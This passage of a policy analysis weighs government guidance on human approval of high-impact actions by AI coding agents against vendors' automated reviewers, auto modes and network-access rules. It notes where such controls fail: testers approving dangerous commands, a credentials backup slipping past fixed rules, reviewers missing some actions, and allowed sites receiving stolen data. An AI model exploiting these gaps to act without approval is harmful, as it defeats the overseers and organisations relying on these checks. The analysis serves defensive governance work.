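The comments to NIST on agent security cite OWASP's list, ISO/IEC 42001 and several of NIST's own publications. This shows that security specialists know about these frameworks, but an organisation can cite a framework without using it, and those that write to NIST about agent security are unlikely to be typical.

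No good figure exists for the share of organisations that follow the six-agency guidance, apply SP 800-53 controls to their coding agents or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers developers' use of such agents. The large developer surveys by JetBrains and Stack Overflow measured how many people use the tools, not how many organisations have adopted these frameworks.

A survey of adoption would be better if it asked about settings that someone can check, such as whether full-access mode is off and whether the agent's logs reach a central server. Asking managers whether they follow a framework wouldn't show how far it has been adopted, because a manager could honestly answer yes while a faulty settings file left every laptop without a sandbox.

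### The disagreement over human approval

The six agencies rely on people to approve high-impact actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that people are bad at this. Governments may therefore seem to be recommending a control that hardly works.

Separating routine actions from high-impact ones resolves part of the conflict. The agencies don't want a person to approve every command, and their guidance wouldn't require a prompt before an agent runs a project's tests. Anthropic also tells auto mode users to review sensitive operations themselves. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that, in comments to NIST, Docusign, Intuit, Okta and ServiceNow all wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint.

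Asking only about high-impact actions also gives the approver a much better reason to read each request. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are high-impact and two of those ten should be refused. If every action produces a prompt, one prompt in 500 should be refused, compared with one in five if only the high-impact actions do.

The experiments so far don't show how well selective approval would work. Anthropic's testers faced a dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, which is the situation selective approval is meant to avoid. The studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan used fewer prompts, but neither tested how developers respond when only high-impact actions in their own projects need approval. The agencies offer no data on how often approvers catch a bad action.

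Selective approval also requires someone to decide which actions are high-impact. Fixed rules work when the danger depends on a known target. For example, an administrator can require approval for every deployment, every push to a shared repository and every command that connects to the production database. Rules work less well when the danger is hidden, as with the credentials backup in the tidying scenario, because the action would not trigger an approval request.

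A model can recognise some of these cases, but the agencies don't want the agentic system to decide when a person is needed. Copilot's assisted mode may go against this advice, depending on whether a separate reviewing model counts as part of the system. The agencies support having a second agent check tasks against policy, so they evidently don't object to automated review itself.

They clearly conflict with the vendors' defaults where an automated reviewer makes the final decision on a high-impact action. If auto mode's reviewer approves a command that changes a production system, the command runs without a person's approval. An organisation that wants to follow the guidance can close much of this gap by setting ask rules for such actions and leaving lower-stakes ones to the automated reviewer.

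Approval requirements are harder to apply to network access. The agencies list outbound connections among the actions that may need approval, but a coding agent might contact package repositories dozens of times in one task. Asking for approval each time would produce so many routine prompts that people would stop reading them. A policy like OpenAI's internal one, which requires approval only for unfamiliar destinations, is a reasonable compromise, though a permitted site can still receive stolen data.

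The agencies want an agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which could leave an overnight job waiting until morning. Claude Code instead lets the agent continue with other work after its reviewer blocks an action. That is compatible with the guidance as long as the reviewer blocks every high-impact action, but it misses some. For unattended work, withholding production credentials altogether is safer because the agent then cannot take those actions.
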